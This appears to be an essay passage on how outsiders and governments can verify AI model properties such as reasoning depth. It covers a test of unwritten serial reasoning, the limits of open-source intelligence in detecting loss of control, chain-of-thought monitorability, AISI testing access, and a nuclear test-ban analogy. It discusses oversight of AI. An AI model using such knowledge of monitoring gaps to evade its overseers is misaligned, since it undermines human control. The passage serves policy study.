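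Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that it covers only Astra's current setting. The public would also need to know the greatest depth at which the model works well.

Outsiders can do some testing. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's models had to follow a chain of additions without writing any reasoning. Astra managed chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4. This is surprising for a model of similar depth, but it doesn't prove anything about the design, since better training might also explain it. The same test couldn't be run on Anthropic's Claude Fable because the requests were blocked.

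Public information is a weak substitute for inside access. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), based on interviews with specialists in open-source intelligence and AI safety, concludes that open-source intelligence alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It can still hint at what a company expects. For example, one OpenAI job advertisement mentioned preparing for possible losses of chain-of-thought monitorability.

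Governments can see more, but only while companies and other governments let them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, a British minister said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, but would not promise that the access was permanent.

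Arms control negotiators have faced the same conflict between verification and secrecy. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verification required inspections, which could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

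An AI agreement could similarly end up covering the size of data centres but not architecture, because outsiders can see only the former. Redwood's interviews would expose less confidential information than a full inspection, but they would rely on staff to answer honestly. Regulators could reduce the incentive for secrecy by treating an unverified depth as if it had crossed the review level. A company would then have to either disclose one number or repeat its safety tests.
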